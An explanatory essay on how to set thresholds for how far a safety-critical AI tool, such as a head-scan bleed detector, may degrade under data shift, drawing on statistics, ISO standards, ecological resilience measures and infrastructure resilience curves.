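# Resilience tolerance thresholds as a model for deciding how far a safety-critical AI system may degrade

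## What has to be specified before an AI system can be said to have degraded too far

When an AI system does a safety-critical job, where its errors can injure or kill people, someone has to decide how much worse it may get before it is taken out of service. A resilience tolerance threshold sets in advance how much disturbance the system should be able to withstand, how low its performance may fall and how quickly it must recover. Ecologists estimate such limits for lakes and grasslands, and engineers write them for power grids and water supplies. For an AI system, the disturbance is usually a change in the data. For example, hospitals buy new scanners, populations age and diseases come and go, and a model that did well at its first test starts to make more mistakes even though the model itself hasn't changed.

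*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians do check tools in use, but by hand and at irregular intervals, and patients may already have come to harm by the time a clinician notices a problem. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a decline can go unnoticed for months, and that during 2026 regulators in the UK, the EU and the US shifted part of their scrutiny of medical AI from before approval to after it. The American College of Radiology will also evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for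 radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Even with more monitoring, someone still has to decide when to act on the results. *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* (Mondaq, 2025) lists "triggers for reassessment" among the topics on which the FDA requested public comments by December 2025, but the request carried no new guidance.

### How the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an AI system meets in use and the data on which its developers trained or validated it. Here X stands for what the system receives, such as a patient's age and blood results, and Y for the fact it has to predict, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by which probability involving X or Y changes.

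In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X), the chance of disease given a particular set of readings, stays the same. This happens when a clinic treating young patients uses a model trained on elderly ones. In label shift, also known as prevalence shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes but P(X | Y) does not, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing how it presents. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for describing shifts, gives the example of sepsis prediction when the profession replaces its diagnostic criteria. A patient with the same readings may count as septic under the old criteria but not under the new ones.

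Real shifts are usually mixed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that in an epidemic the disease becomes more common, and its symptoms may also change because the pathogen mutates or a vaccine is only partly effective. They conclude that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. A harmful shift worsens performance by more than the tolerated amount; any other shift is benign, however much the data change. In one of their simulated examples, the share of positive cases falls from 70% to 30%, but the model still separates positive from negative cases well. An alarm that responded to any change in the data would go off unnecessarily.

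Whether a shift is harmful also depends on what one measures. Suppose sepsis affects 10% of patients in the hospital that supplied the training data and 20% in the hospital that bought the model. Guan and colleagues use this case to show how a model can come to understate risk, because the probabilities it reports are too low for the new hospital. But if septic patients look the same in both hospitals, a fixed cutoff catches the same share of them. The shift therefore harms anyone who relies on the stated probabilities, but not someone who only measures the share of cases missed. Guan and colleagues also describe a study in which something similar happened to seven models for acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models went on ranking patients by risk about as well as before, while their stated probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems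 in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on the early detection of cancer in the oesophagus, lists three points at which developers have to deal with a change in prevalence: when they recalibrate the model, choose the cutoff and assess performance.

### From two questions to a list of parts

In research on resilience, ecologists mostly study how large a disturbance a system can take before it stops behaving as it should, while engineers mostly study how fast it recovers. Someone deciding how far an AI system may degrade needs to know both.

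Systems engineers already have a form for specifying this. *System Resilience*, an entry by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in a systems engineering reference guide, gives a working definition of resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity", and divides it into avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. A requirement that follows the entry's pattern names the system, the adversity, the stress the adversity puts on the system (with units and a value), the capability at risk, the time frame and the target the system has to achieve. Candidate metrics include the maximum depth and duration of an outage. Much of this applies directly to AI. For a tool that reads head scans, the adversity might be a new scanning protocol, the stress might be the share of scans that use it, and the capability at risk might be detecting bleeds.

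Saying that an AI tool has degraded too far also requires a performance measure, such as the share of bleeds it misses, and a statement of which patients the measure covers, since an average can hide a decline in one group. It requires a starting point, which is the tool's nominal performance, the level established at validation. It also requires a performance floor, the worst performance at which the tool may stay in service. For an error rate, the floor is the highest rate allowed. The gap between nominal performance and the floor is the tolerated degradation.

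The statistical literature has a standard way of writing this part. With R for an error rate and ε for the tolerated degradation, a shift is harmful when

R(in use) > R(nominal) + ε.

Podkopaev and Ramdas, Dolin and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues all give some version of this inequality and leave ε to the user. Dolin and colleagues call it "a user-defined threshold" and add that it should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful drop. That is reasonable in papers about statistical tests, because the right number depends on the consequences of an error, which no test can reveal, but it leaves the hardest part of the specification to whoever runs the system. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for an absolute limit, such as a warning when accuracy drops below 80% rather than 5% below its level in training. The two kinds of limit can start at the same value and later differ. If someone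 remeasures nominal performance after every small decline, a relative limit moves down with it, and the system can get much worse without ever crossing that limit.

Besides a floor, which sets how bad performance may get, the specification needs a robustness range, which gives the kinds and sizes of change in the data under which performance stays acceptable. The range is needed because operators often know about a change before they can measure its effect on performance. A hospital, for example, knows months ahead that it will replace its scanners, but it learns the system's miss rate on the new ones only after they have been running for a while.

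An AI specification also needs a detection rule that sets which cases to check, how often, and what result counts as an alarm. A blackout is obvious, but a missed bleed looks like a clean scan until the patient gets worse or a second reader goes back to the images. Dolin and colleagues stress that the true answers needed to check a model often arrive late, cost a lot or never come at all. Slow declines are even harder to detect. Guan and colleagues cite a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for more than a year, then declined so gradually that only continued checking would have shown it. Brtis and colleagues' pattern has a slot for how to determine the metric but none for a rule that triggers action, so an AI specification has to add one. Since withdrawing a system takes time, the alarm level should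 be stricter than the floor.

A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It requires developers to fix and justify their thresholds before the assessment. Once the network is in operation, its operators must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds to it, more often where the risk is higher. Fixing the thresholds beforehand matters because a hospital that depends on a tool, and chooses the limit after seeing the tool decline, will be tempted to set it just below the tool's current performance. But the draft contains no rule for withdrawing a system that fails the check, or for returning it to use.

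The specification also needs rules for withdrawing the system and returning it to service. When the system is withdrawn, a fallback has to do its job, perhaps unaided staff or a simpler system. Unlike a town in a power cut, a hospital that switches off its AI scan reader still has radiologists, so withdrawal replaces one level of performance with another, and the specification should state the new level. It should also set a recovery threshold, which is the performance a repaired system has to show before it returns, and say what evidence is required. Good results on last year's scans are weak evidence that a retrained model has recovered. Finally, time limits should cover both how long the system may run below the performance floor before withdrawal is complete and how long the fallback may carry the work.

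Written out as a sentence pattern of the kind Brtis and colleagues use, the whole specification looks like this:

> Under [kinds and sizes of shift], the system shall keep [performance measure], nominally [value], no worse than [floor]. If [detection rule] raises an alarm, [fallback] shall take over within [time]. The system may resume operation when it meets [recovery threshold], and the fallback shall not run for longer than [time].

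A limit on the error rate cannot catch every kind of failure. Guan and colleagues distinguish shifts, which affect many cases at once, from anomalies, in which a single unreadable image or extreme laboratory value leads a model to a confident but wrong answer. One anomaly hardly changes the error rate, so each input has to be checked as it arrives.

### What "robustness range" means

The robustness range has the least settled name of these parts, but the idea is familiar. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that since no model copes with every shift, evaluators should find out which types and degrees of shift a given model can handle. This describes a robustness range, though "can handle" has no definite meaning until a performance floor is specified.

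ISO/IEC 24029-2, the published standard on formal methods (ISO, 2023), defines "domain", "stability" and "sensitivity", among other terms, but not "robustness range". It comes closest in its discussion of stability, where it allows the open-ended question "what is the largest stable domain?" But stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and a stable network can still perform badly. After a concept shift, a perfectly stable network will keep giving answers that used to be right. One of the standard's examples of a domain is more useful because it gives both a kind of change and a size. It describes a face detector whose performance degrades once the camera's view moves above 30 degrees or below 20 degrees from straight on.

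The 2025 draft does not define "robustness range" either, but it comes closer in substance. It calls for developers to describe in advance the kinds of challenge the network will face, their variability and their intensity, and it counts a network as robust in a given respect if the measured drop in performance is smaller than the threshold. This gives a yes or no for each condition tested, and a robustness range would be the set of all conditions for which the answer is yes. The draft also notes that a change in the mix of familiar cases can matter, as when a speech recognizer meant for equal numbers of men and women ends up with 80% men. ISO's catalogue lists the draft as under development, with voting closed. A European draft on the accuracy and robustness of AI systems may yet supply a definition; a listing by the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives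 January 2027 as that draft's date.

Other fields call things robust more often than they specify a range. IUPAC's *ruggedness of a measurement procedure*, an entry in the standard chemistry glossary, defines a rugged or robust procedure as one that can "maintain acceptable performance under minor changes in operating conditions". The definition includes a performance floor ("acceptable") and a shift in conditions ("minor changes") but quantifies neither.

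### A tool that reads head scans

In an invented example, a hospital sees 20 patients a day with a bleed inside the skull and uses an AI tool to find the bleeds on head scans. The performance measure is the miss rate, the share of bleeds the tool fails to flag. The hospital can choose between two models, A and B. Both miss 5% of bleeds at validation, so 5% is each model's nominal performance.

That figure is realistic. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* followed three tools through more than 15 months of routine practice, in which they missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 scans with a bleed, or roughly 3%, 5% and 7%. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found a much wider spread across the market, with reported detection rates from 68% to 100% of bleeds. Results were weaker in studies that followed new patients than in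 studies of old scans.

The hospital has begun to use a new scan protocol, meaning the settings with which the scanner takes and processes its images. The protocol changes the images and leaves the bleeds as they were, so this is a shift in the inputs. At present it accounts for 10% of bleeds, and the two models cope with it differently:

| Model | Miss rate, old protocol | Miss rate, new protocol | Miss rate, all bleeds |
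|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| B | 4.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

The hospital sets a provisional floor at a miss rate of 10%, a figure that still needs justification. Both models' miss rates over all bleeds are well below 10%, and a buyer who saw only the last column would have no reason to prefer either. On new-protocol scans alone, A already exceeds the 10% limit and B is just within it.

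## What ecological resilience measures, and which parts fit an AI system

Since the 1970s, ecologists have been trying to measure something like a robustness range for lakes, forests and fisheries. Some of their methods suit an AI system, but others depend on an ecosystem's ability to recover by itself, which most AI systems lack.

### Two meanings of resilience

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between species.

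Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks forests in eastern Canada. Budworms are very rare for decades, then multiply after a run of dry years and destroy much of the mature balsam fir. Spruce and birch survive the outbreaks better, and without the outbreaks the fir would crowd them out. The large swings in budworm numbers therefore keep all these trees in the forest. Holling calls this system highly unstable and very resilient. Fish stocks in the Great Lakes were the reverse. They lived in steady surroundings and fluctuated little, but people disrupted them easily.

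Other ecologists use "resilience" for something close to what Holling called stability. *Return times and resilience* cites a 1991 definition by the ecologist Stuart Pimm, in which resilience is the speed at which a displaced variable returns to equilibrium. Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, blamed the confusion over whether complex ecosystems are more stable on the many meanings of "complexity" and "stability". Both meanings of resilience are still in use, so if a specification requires a "resilient" AI system without saying which is meant, the requirement could be for a wide margin of safety or for quick repair.

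### A ball in a valley

Ecologists usually picture an ecosystem as a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the number of fish in a lake, and the ball always rolls downhill. The bottom of a valley, where it comes to rest, is a stable equilibrium. The basin of attraction is all the positions from which the ball rolls to that point, and the ridge around the basin is its edge, or threshold. After a disturbance, the ball rolls back if it is still inside the basin, but settles somewhere else if it has crossed the ridge.

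*Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) collects the measures researchers have built on this picture and defines them exactly. In the table, *a* is the resting point, *x* is the ball's current position, and *y* and *z* are points on the edge, on opposite sides of *a*.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Width of the basin at its narrowest, measured through the resting point | min distance(*y*, *z*) |
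| Distance to threshold | Distance from the resting point to the nearest edge | min distance(*a*, *y*) |
| Precariousness | Distance from the current position to the nearest edge | min distance(*x*, *y*) |
| Basin stability | Chance that a disturbance leaves the ball inside the basin | ∫ ρ(*x*) d*x*, taken over the basin |
| Characteristic return time | Time in which a small displacement shrinks to 1/e, about 37%, of its size | 1/α |

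Here ρ(*x*) is the probability density of the ball's position after a disturbance, and α is the rate at which small displacements die away. Despite its name, a larger precariousness means a safer system. It becomes negative once the ball is outside the basin.

These measures can disagree about the same system. One of Krakovská and colleagues' examples is a system whose state *x* changes at the rate

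d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*x* − 1/ε)(*x* + ε),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 (here it has nothing to do with tolerated degradation). The resting point is 0 and the edges are at −ε and 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the edges are at −0.1 and 10, so the latitude is 10.1 but the distance to threshold is only 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the latitude grows to about 100 while the nearest edge moves in to 0.01. The characteristic return time is 1 in both cases, because the slope of the equation at the resting point is always −1. Someone who tracked only the speed of recovery from small disturbances would see no change as the edge came ten times closer.

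The direction of the disturbance matters too. If disturbances can only push *x* upwards, the edge at −0.1 is irrelevant and the distance to threshold is 10. Basin stability accounts for this by weighting each disturbance by its probability. The system with ε = 0.1 stays in its basin 55% of the time if disturbances are equally likely to put *x* anywhere between −1 and 1, and always stays there if the range is 0 to 1.

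Return times are also harder to interpret than they look. A ball that has nearly gone over a ridge rolls back slowly, because the ground near the top is almost flat. *Return times and resilience* points out that the long return times ecologists associate with a loss of resilience come from this slow movement near the ridge, whereas Pimm's definition applies near the resting point. Krakovská and colleagues describe simulations of phosphorus in lakes where those dominated by plankton-eating fish were more resilient than those dominated by fish that eat other fish when judged by the characteristic return time, but less resilient when judged by a return time that covered the whole recovery.

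All of these measures apply to a single disturbance, or to disturbances so far apart that the system recovers fully in between. Flow-kick resilience covers repeated disturbances, or kicks, that may come before the system has fully recovered. The system receives a kick of fixed size, recovers for a fixed time, receives another kick, and so on. A combination of kick size and recovery time counts as tolerable if the system never reaches the edge of its basin.

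Krakovská and colleagues illustrate this with two model fish populations. Both settle at 100 kilotonnes, collapse if they fall below 20, and have the same characteristic return time. If a fishery removes 24 kilotonnes every six months, one population survives and the other collapses. The one that collapses grows more slowly at sizes between 20 and 100 kilotonnes, so each catch starts from a lower level than the one before. Neither distance to threshold nor characteristic return time can be used to predict which population will collapse.

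### Why a cloudy lake can stay cloudy

In a clear, shallow lake, light reaches plants on the bottom, and the plants hold the sediment in place. As nutrients run in from farms and sewers, algae multiply. At some point they block enough light to kill the plants, wind and fish stir up the bare sediment, and the lake turns cloudy. If the nutrients fall back to the level at which the lake clouded, it doesn't clear, because the plants are gone and can't grow back without enough light.

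This is hysteresis, which means that the state of the system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. To use invented figures, a lake might turn cloudy when phosphorus reaches 100 micrograms per litre and clear only when phosphorus falls to 50. At 75, the lake could be clear or cloudy, depending on whether phosphorus had risen from below 50 or fallen from above 100. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, note that hysteresis makes policy errors more serious, since people may not be able to undo the damage by stopping what caused it.

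Slow recovery can be mistaken for hysteresis. In several lakes that Holling describes, conditions gradually became less extreme after towns diverted their sewage, and nutrients stored in the sediment slowed the recovery. A lake like that needs only time, whereas a lake with hysteresis stays cloudy until conditions change further, such as through a deeper cut in nutrients.

### What carries over to a trained model

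An AI model with fixed weights, the numbers it learned in training, has no tendency to return to good performance by itself. If a hospital's scans change and the AI tool reading them starts to miss more bleeds, it will keep missing them until the scans change back or someone repairs the tool. If the scans do change back, performance recovers at once, because the weights never changed. A fixed model therefore has no return time of its own and no hysteresis. A hospital can measure how long its staff and supplier take to repair the tool, and engineers plot that kind of recovery in resilience curves, but the repair time depends on the organization as much as on the model.

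Holling's idea of persistence doesn't fit an AI system either. A forest can count as resilient while its insect populations rise and collapse, but no hospital would accept a tool whose miss rate swung between 2% and 40%, even if it always recovered. Holling similarly observed that when a device is built to do specific tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions, people care about consistent performance and want to correct small departures immediately. The scan reader also has a specific task, but its conditions are less predictable.

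The distance to an edge does apply to an AI system, with one adjustment. In the ball picture, a disturbance moves the ball, but a new scanning protocol is more like a change in the landscape because it alters the conditions in which the model works. Krakovská and colleagues include a measure for this, the distance to bifurcation, which is how far a condition can shift before the system's behaviour changes in kind. An AI tool's behaviour may not change in kind, so its edge is the point where performance falls to the minimum that someone has set.

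The head-scan example shows why this distance is worth knowing. Suppose that a share *s* of bleeds is scanned under the new protocol and that each model's miss rate on each protocol stays the same. Then the miss rates over all bleeds are

Model A: 4% + 10% × *s*
Model B: 4.5% + 5% × *s*

Model A reaches the provisional floor of 10% when *s* is 60%. Model B never reaches it, because it misses 9.5% even when every scan uses the new protocol. The two models have the same nominal performance, but with the share now at 10%, A is 50 percentage points from its edge and B has no edge in this direction. A version of basin stability can also be calculated. If the hospital thought every share between 10% and 100% equally likely next year, A would have a 56% chance of staying within its floor and B would be certain to.

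These distances hold only for one kind of change. Holling describes a small crater lake in Italy that barely changed from about 2000 BC until Roman times, even as the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. The Romans then built the Via Cassia, a road that subtly changed how water reached the lake, and the whole ecosystem changed quickly. Similarly, a scan reader that copes with any share of new-protocol scans might fail on scans of children. Krakovská and colleagues also show that stretching or otherwise distorting the scale used to measure the state changes most of their distances. A distance of 50 percentage points of new-protocol scans is therefore meaningful, but we can't compare it directly with a distance in image noise or patient age.

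Repeated shocks also carry over, provided that one counts the people who repair the tool as part of the system. Suppose that each of a series of software updates to the scanners adds 3 percentage points to a tool's miss rate, and that by the time the next update arrives, the supplier has repaired half of the accumulated damage. Starting from 5%, the miss rate peaks at 8% after the first update, 9.5% after the second and 10.25% after the third, which is past the floor. In general, if each shock adds *k* points and a fraction *r* of the damage remains when the next one arrives, the peak damage approaches

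*k* / (1 − *r*).

Here that is 3 / 0.5 = 6 points, one more than the 5 points tolerated. To stay above the floor indefinitely, the supplier would have to repair at least 60% of the damage between updates. The tool would have passed a test of one update at a time, since 8% is well within the limit.

Krakovská and colleagues describe rate-induced tipping, in which a system that could adjust to a slow change fails when the same change happens too fast. This can't happen to a fixed model. At a share of 40%, Model A misses 8% of bleeds whether the hospital took a week or a year to reach that share. But speed determines how long people have to respond. If the share rises by 5 points a month, Model A reaches its edge in ten months; at 25 points a month, it takes two. A hospital that needs three months to replace the model can manage only the slower change.

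Continually retrained systems are a partial exception. When a system regularly learns from recent, correctly labelled cases, retraining tends to restore its performance after a shift, so it does have something like a return time. It can also suffer something like rate-induced tipping if the data keep changing faster than retraining can adjust. But retraining can also make performance worse. Suppose the labels come from the reports of radiologists who have come to rely on the tool. A bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss then enters the training data as a clean scan, and the next version learns to miss others like it. Going back to the old protocol wouldn't necessarily undo this, because the weights have changed, so the system would have hysteresis. Experiments would be needed to find out how often this happens, and a good deal would depend on where the labels come from. Unlike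 someone managing a lake, a hospital can keep a copy of the old weights and reload them.

### Can anyone read thresholds off the data?

*Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* defines an ecological threshold as a point or zone where an ecosystem changes relatively quickly from one condition to another. If thresholds are common and visible in data, managers can look for them and stay on the safe side. Norberg and colleagues list many reported cases, in shallow lakes, coral reefs and elsewhere, but they distinguish the number of cases that support a theory, *n*, from the proportion that do, *p* = *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of relevant studies. Journals publish striking examples of thresholds more readily than studies that find none, so *n* can grow without anyone learning much about *p*.

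A 2020 synthesis led by one of Norberg's co-authors looked for thresholds beyond the striking examples. It covered 36 sets of pooled studies with about 4,600 measurements, most of them collected for other purposes. Each measurement compared a property of an ecosystem, such as plant growth, with and without a pressure such as warming or fertilizer. In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed as the pressure increased. If there were a threshold, responses should also become more varied once some ecosystems had crossed it. The variation changed significantly in eight sets, but only three of those fitted the pattern a threshold would produce. If ecosystems jumped between two alternative states, the responses should fall into two clusters, but this happened in none of the 36 sets.

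The researchers then ran the same tests on simulated data with known thresholds. The tests found the thresholds when there was little noise, but missed many of them when noise was moderate. The synthesis is therefore good evidence that thresholds are rarely detected in pooled data, but much weaker evidence that they are rare in nature.

Critics built on this in a published reply, arguing that if every lake has a sharp threshold but at a different nutrient level, pooling the lakes produces a smooth curve. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists is useful even when nobody knows where it is, and cited experiments in which people who knew of one took less from a shared resource. The original team answered that the participants had been told there was a threshold, whereas people who manage real ecosystems seldom know whether there is one. *Special feature*, an overview of research on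 long-term ecological records, objects that the experiments in the synthesis were mostly too short to capture anything like the several reorganizations recorded in sediments, which occurred in response to outside changes. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* describes threshold responses as common but difficult to predict. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can locate a threshold in time to use it.

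AI developers are better placed than ecologists here because they can measure one model's miss rate on many different mixtures of scans, whereas ecologists can't run tests like this on a lake. Developers also don't need to pool different models to get enough data. But the synthesis is still a reason not to wait for a visible break. Model A's miss rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the share of new-protocol scans, with no unusual change at 60%. A hospital that waited for a sudden drop in performance would let the model fall below its floor.

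### Placing the limit at the cautious end

When scientists can only narrow a threshold down to a range, they still have to decide where to put the limit. The best-known attempt is the planetary boundaries framework, which sets nine limits on human pressure on the Earth. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues) describes these limits as safe levels that are very likely to keep the planet in conditions like those of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) found that humanity had crossed six of them.

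When a threshold is uncertain, the framework places the limit at the cautious end of the range, which people would reach first. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* discusses biodiversity as an example. One proposal put the threshold somewhere between 30% and 90% of the original number of plants and animals remaining. The cautious limit is 90% because declining numbers reach it first.

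To apply the rule to the scan reader, suppose the hospital has tested few new-protocol scans, so Model A's miss rate on them could be anywhere between 12% and 18%. If the rate is 12%, A reaches its floor when new-protocol scans make up 75% of the total. If it is 18%, A reaches its floor at a 43% share. The cautious limit is therefore 43%, well below the best estimate of 60%. The rule also changes the result for Model B. If B's miss rate on new-protocol scans could be as high as 13%, B could also reach its floor, at a share of about 65%.

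A cautious limit is less useful when the range behind it is wide. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* argues that a range of 30% to 90% is too wide to help policymakers much. It adds that much of the Earth's land has already passed the 90% limit, yet most ecosystems there still function. Either the damage takes a long time to appear or the limit is too strict, and we can't tell which from this observation alone. A hospital has less excuse for a wide range because it can usually narrow it by testing more scans.

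Critics also doubt that a threshold always exists. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* holds that the planetary boundaries concept depends on ecological thresholds, but the framework's defenders have written that a planetary boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* (2018) quotes this line and objects that the difference between boundaries, tipping points and safe operating spaces is hard to follow. In *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) replied that work with other scientists had already widened the biodiversity boundary to cover genetic and functional diversity, with clear definitions of both. The doubt about thresholds has less force against a performance floor for an AI system. A 10% miss rate can be unacceptable even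 if nothing changes abruptly at 10%, as long as whoever sets the floor can say why.

That justification can't come from the data alone. In *Bounding the Planetary Future*, the geographer Noel Castree similarly accuses the scientists who proposed planetary boundaries of bringing in values under the cover of science, and argues that a safe operating space should start an open debate about what sort of Earth people want. The cautious-end rule is also a value judgement, since it risks stopping too early in order to avoid stopping too late. For the hospital, stopping too early means losing a tool that might still be catching bleeds that tired radiologists would miss.

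Limits can also become targets. The 2020 synthesis notes that governments tend to set fishing quotas near the top of the range scientists give for a sustainable catch, and that farmers often use the maximum permitted amount of pesticide even where much less would work. A limit on how far an AI system may degrade could have the same effect. A supplier who knows that a hospital will accept a miss rate of 10% has less reason to repair a tool whose miss rate has risen from 5% to 9%.

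## What infrastructure resilience curves measure, and how they have been applied to AI

After a storm brings down power lines, engineers can record how many customers have electricity each hour until supply returns to normal. A plot of that record is a resilience curve. Unlike ecologists' return times, a resilience curve also suits a system that recovers only when someone repairs it, such as an AI that reads hospital scans.

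### The curve and its milestones

Bruneau and colleagues introduced the curve in 2003, in work on how communities withstand earthquakes. In their version, performance drops at once, repairs begin immediately and performance climbs back in a roughly straight line, so the lost performance forms a triangle. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications, most of which simulate disasters rather than record real ones, and found that later authors had added more stages. Five milestones are common. For the scan reader, they might look like this:

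1. *t*₁, exposure: on day 0 the hospital installs new scanner software but keeps its old settings.
2. *t*₂, start of the disruption: on day 3 staff begin to use the new settings, and the tool's performance starts to fall.
3. *t*₃, end of the decline: by day 5 every scan uses the new settings, and performance stops falling.
4. *t*₄, start of recovery: on day 12 the supplier begins to install a repaired model, one scanner at a time.
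5. *t*₅, end of recovery: on day 15 performance is back to normal.

An AI tool differs most from a power grid in the week between *t*₃ and *t*₄, because that week includes the time before anyone notices the problem.

Many real curves are less tidy. Performance may rise briefly before it falls, stall halfway through recovery or never return to normal. Poulin and Kane therefore urge analysts to define their milestones explicitly. In the publications they reviewed, "recovery time" sometimes runs from *t*₂ to *t*₅ and sometimes from *t*₃ to *t*₅. In this example, those periods last 12 and 10 days, although the repair itself takes only 3. A supplier that had promised recovery within 10 days could use the shorter period to claim it had kept its promise, and the hospital could dispute this by using the longer one.

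Two analysts who mark the stages by hand can also get different results from the same curve. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained four kinds of classifier to mark the stages automatically, using data from simulated wireless networks in which up to three of four transmitters failed. They measured performance with the F1 score, which counts both missed points and false ones. On networks left out of the training, every classifier scored above 97% for normal operation and disruption, but the best score for recovery was 74.3%. The classifiers mostly mistook recovery for continuing disruption.

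Even so, the best classifiers' estimates of the total performance lost were off by less than 1% on average for the networks, and by less than 10% for a simulated airport. The total runs from the start of the disruption to the end of recovery, so misplacing the boundary between disruption and recovery doesn't change it, though it would make a measure of recovery speed less accurate.

### Six ways to summarize a curve

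Engineers usually reduce each curve to one or more numbers so they can compare systems. Poulin and Kane sort these numbers into six classes. In the table, *P*(*t*) is performance at time *t* (higher is better), *N* is nominal performance, and *F* is the performance floor, which infrastructure engineers call a critical threshold.

| Class | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Depth of impact | *N* − *P*(*t*₃) |
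| Duration | Length of the disruption | *t*₅ − *t*₂ |
| Integral | Cumulative impact, the area between nominal and actual performance | ∫ [*N* − *P*(*t*)] d*t* |
| Rate | Average speed of recovery | [*P*(*t*₅) − *P*(*t*₄)] / (*t*₅ − *t*₄) |
| Threshold | Residual capacity, the margin above the floor | *P*(*t*₃) − *F* |
| Ensemble | Weighted sum of other metrics | *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + … |

Integral metrics are the most popular, probably because they combine depth and duration. Many authors call the result "resilience", which Poulin and Kane advise against because no single number describes everything about how a system copes. A common version divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the nominal one. The result depends heavily on the period it covers. Suppose the scan reader's sensitivity, the share of bleeds it finds, drops from 95% to 75% for two days. Over a 10-day period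 the tool keeps 95.8% of its normal performance, over 30 days 98.6%, and over a year 99.9%. A supplier who could choose the period after an incident could therefore make almost any short failure look trivial. Poulin and Kane recommend a fixed period that doesn't depend on when each curve starts to fall or finishes recovering.

Duration metrics have a different weakness, because a system that never fully recovers has no defined recovery time. Some analysts therefore measure the time to reach a lower level, such as 95% of normal daily ridership for a transit system.

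Ensemble metrics require someone to decide how much each part counts, and researchers who propose these metrics seldom test their weights. Someone must also decide whether to multiply the parts, in which case a single zero makes the whole score zero, or add them, in which case a good result on one part can make up for a terrible result on another.

Poulin and Kane found no consensus on the best metric. Only one of the 273 publications they reviewed was designed to compare metrics directly. It applied a threshold metric and an integral metric to a traffic system, and the two led to different recommendations.

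### Two incidents with the same area

Such a disagreement can arise with the scan reader. Its nominal sensitivity is 95% (a 5% miss rate), and its provisional floor is 90% (a 10% miss rate). Suppose sensitivity falls to 75% for 2 days in one incident and to 91% for 10 days in another. Both incidents lose 40 point-days (20 points × 2 days and 4 points × 10 days).

| | 75% for 2 days | 91% for 10 days |
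|---|---|---|
| Cumulative impact | 40 point-days | 40 point-days |
| Extra bleeds missed, at 20 bleeds a day | 8 | 8 |
| Stays at or above the 90% floor? | No | Yes |
| Recovers within 5 days? | Yes | No |
| Residual capacity | −15 points | +1 point |
| Brittleness | 30 point-days | 0 |

The last four rows are threshold metrics. The simplest, threshold adherence, records whether performance stayed above a critical level, recovered within a time limit, or both. With a critical level of 90% and an invented time limit of five days, each incident passes one test and fails the other. Residual capacity measures how much room was left when performance was lowest. Other threshold metrics modify an existing score, for example by setting it to zero whenever performance falls below the critical level.

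Poulin and Kane credit brittleness to Craig Rieger of Idaho National Laboratory. It is the part of the lost area that lies below the critical level:

brittleness = ∫ max(*F* − *P*(*t*), 0) d*t*.

The 2-day incident stays 15 points below the floor for both days, so its brittleness is 30 point-days. In *Resilient Control Systems Practical Metrics Basis for Defining Mission Impact*, Rieger (2014) describes resilience in industrial control systems as operating "at an acceptable level of normalcy" despite disturbances or threats, and uses an imaginary chemical plant as the example. The word "acceptable" makes a minimum level part of the definition.

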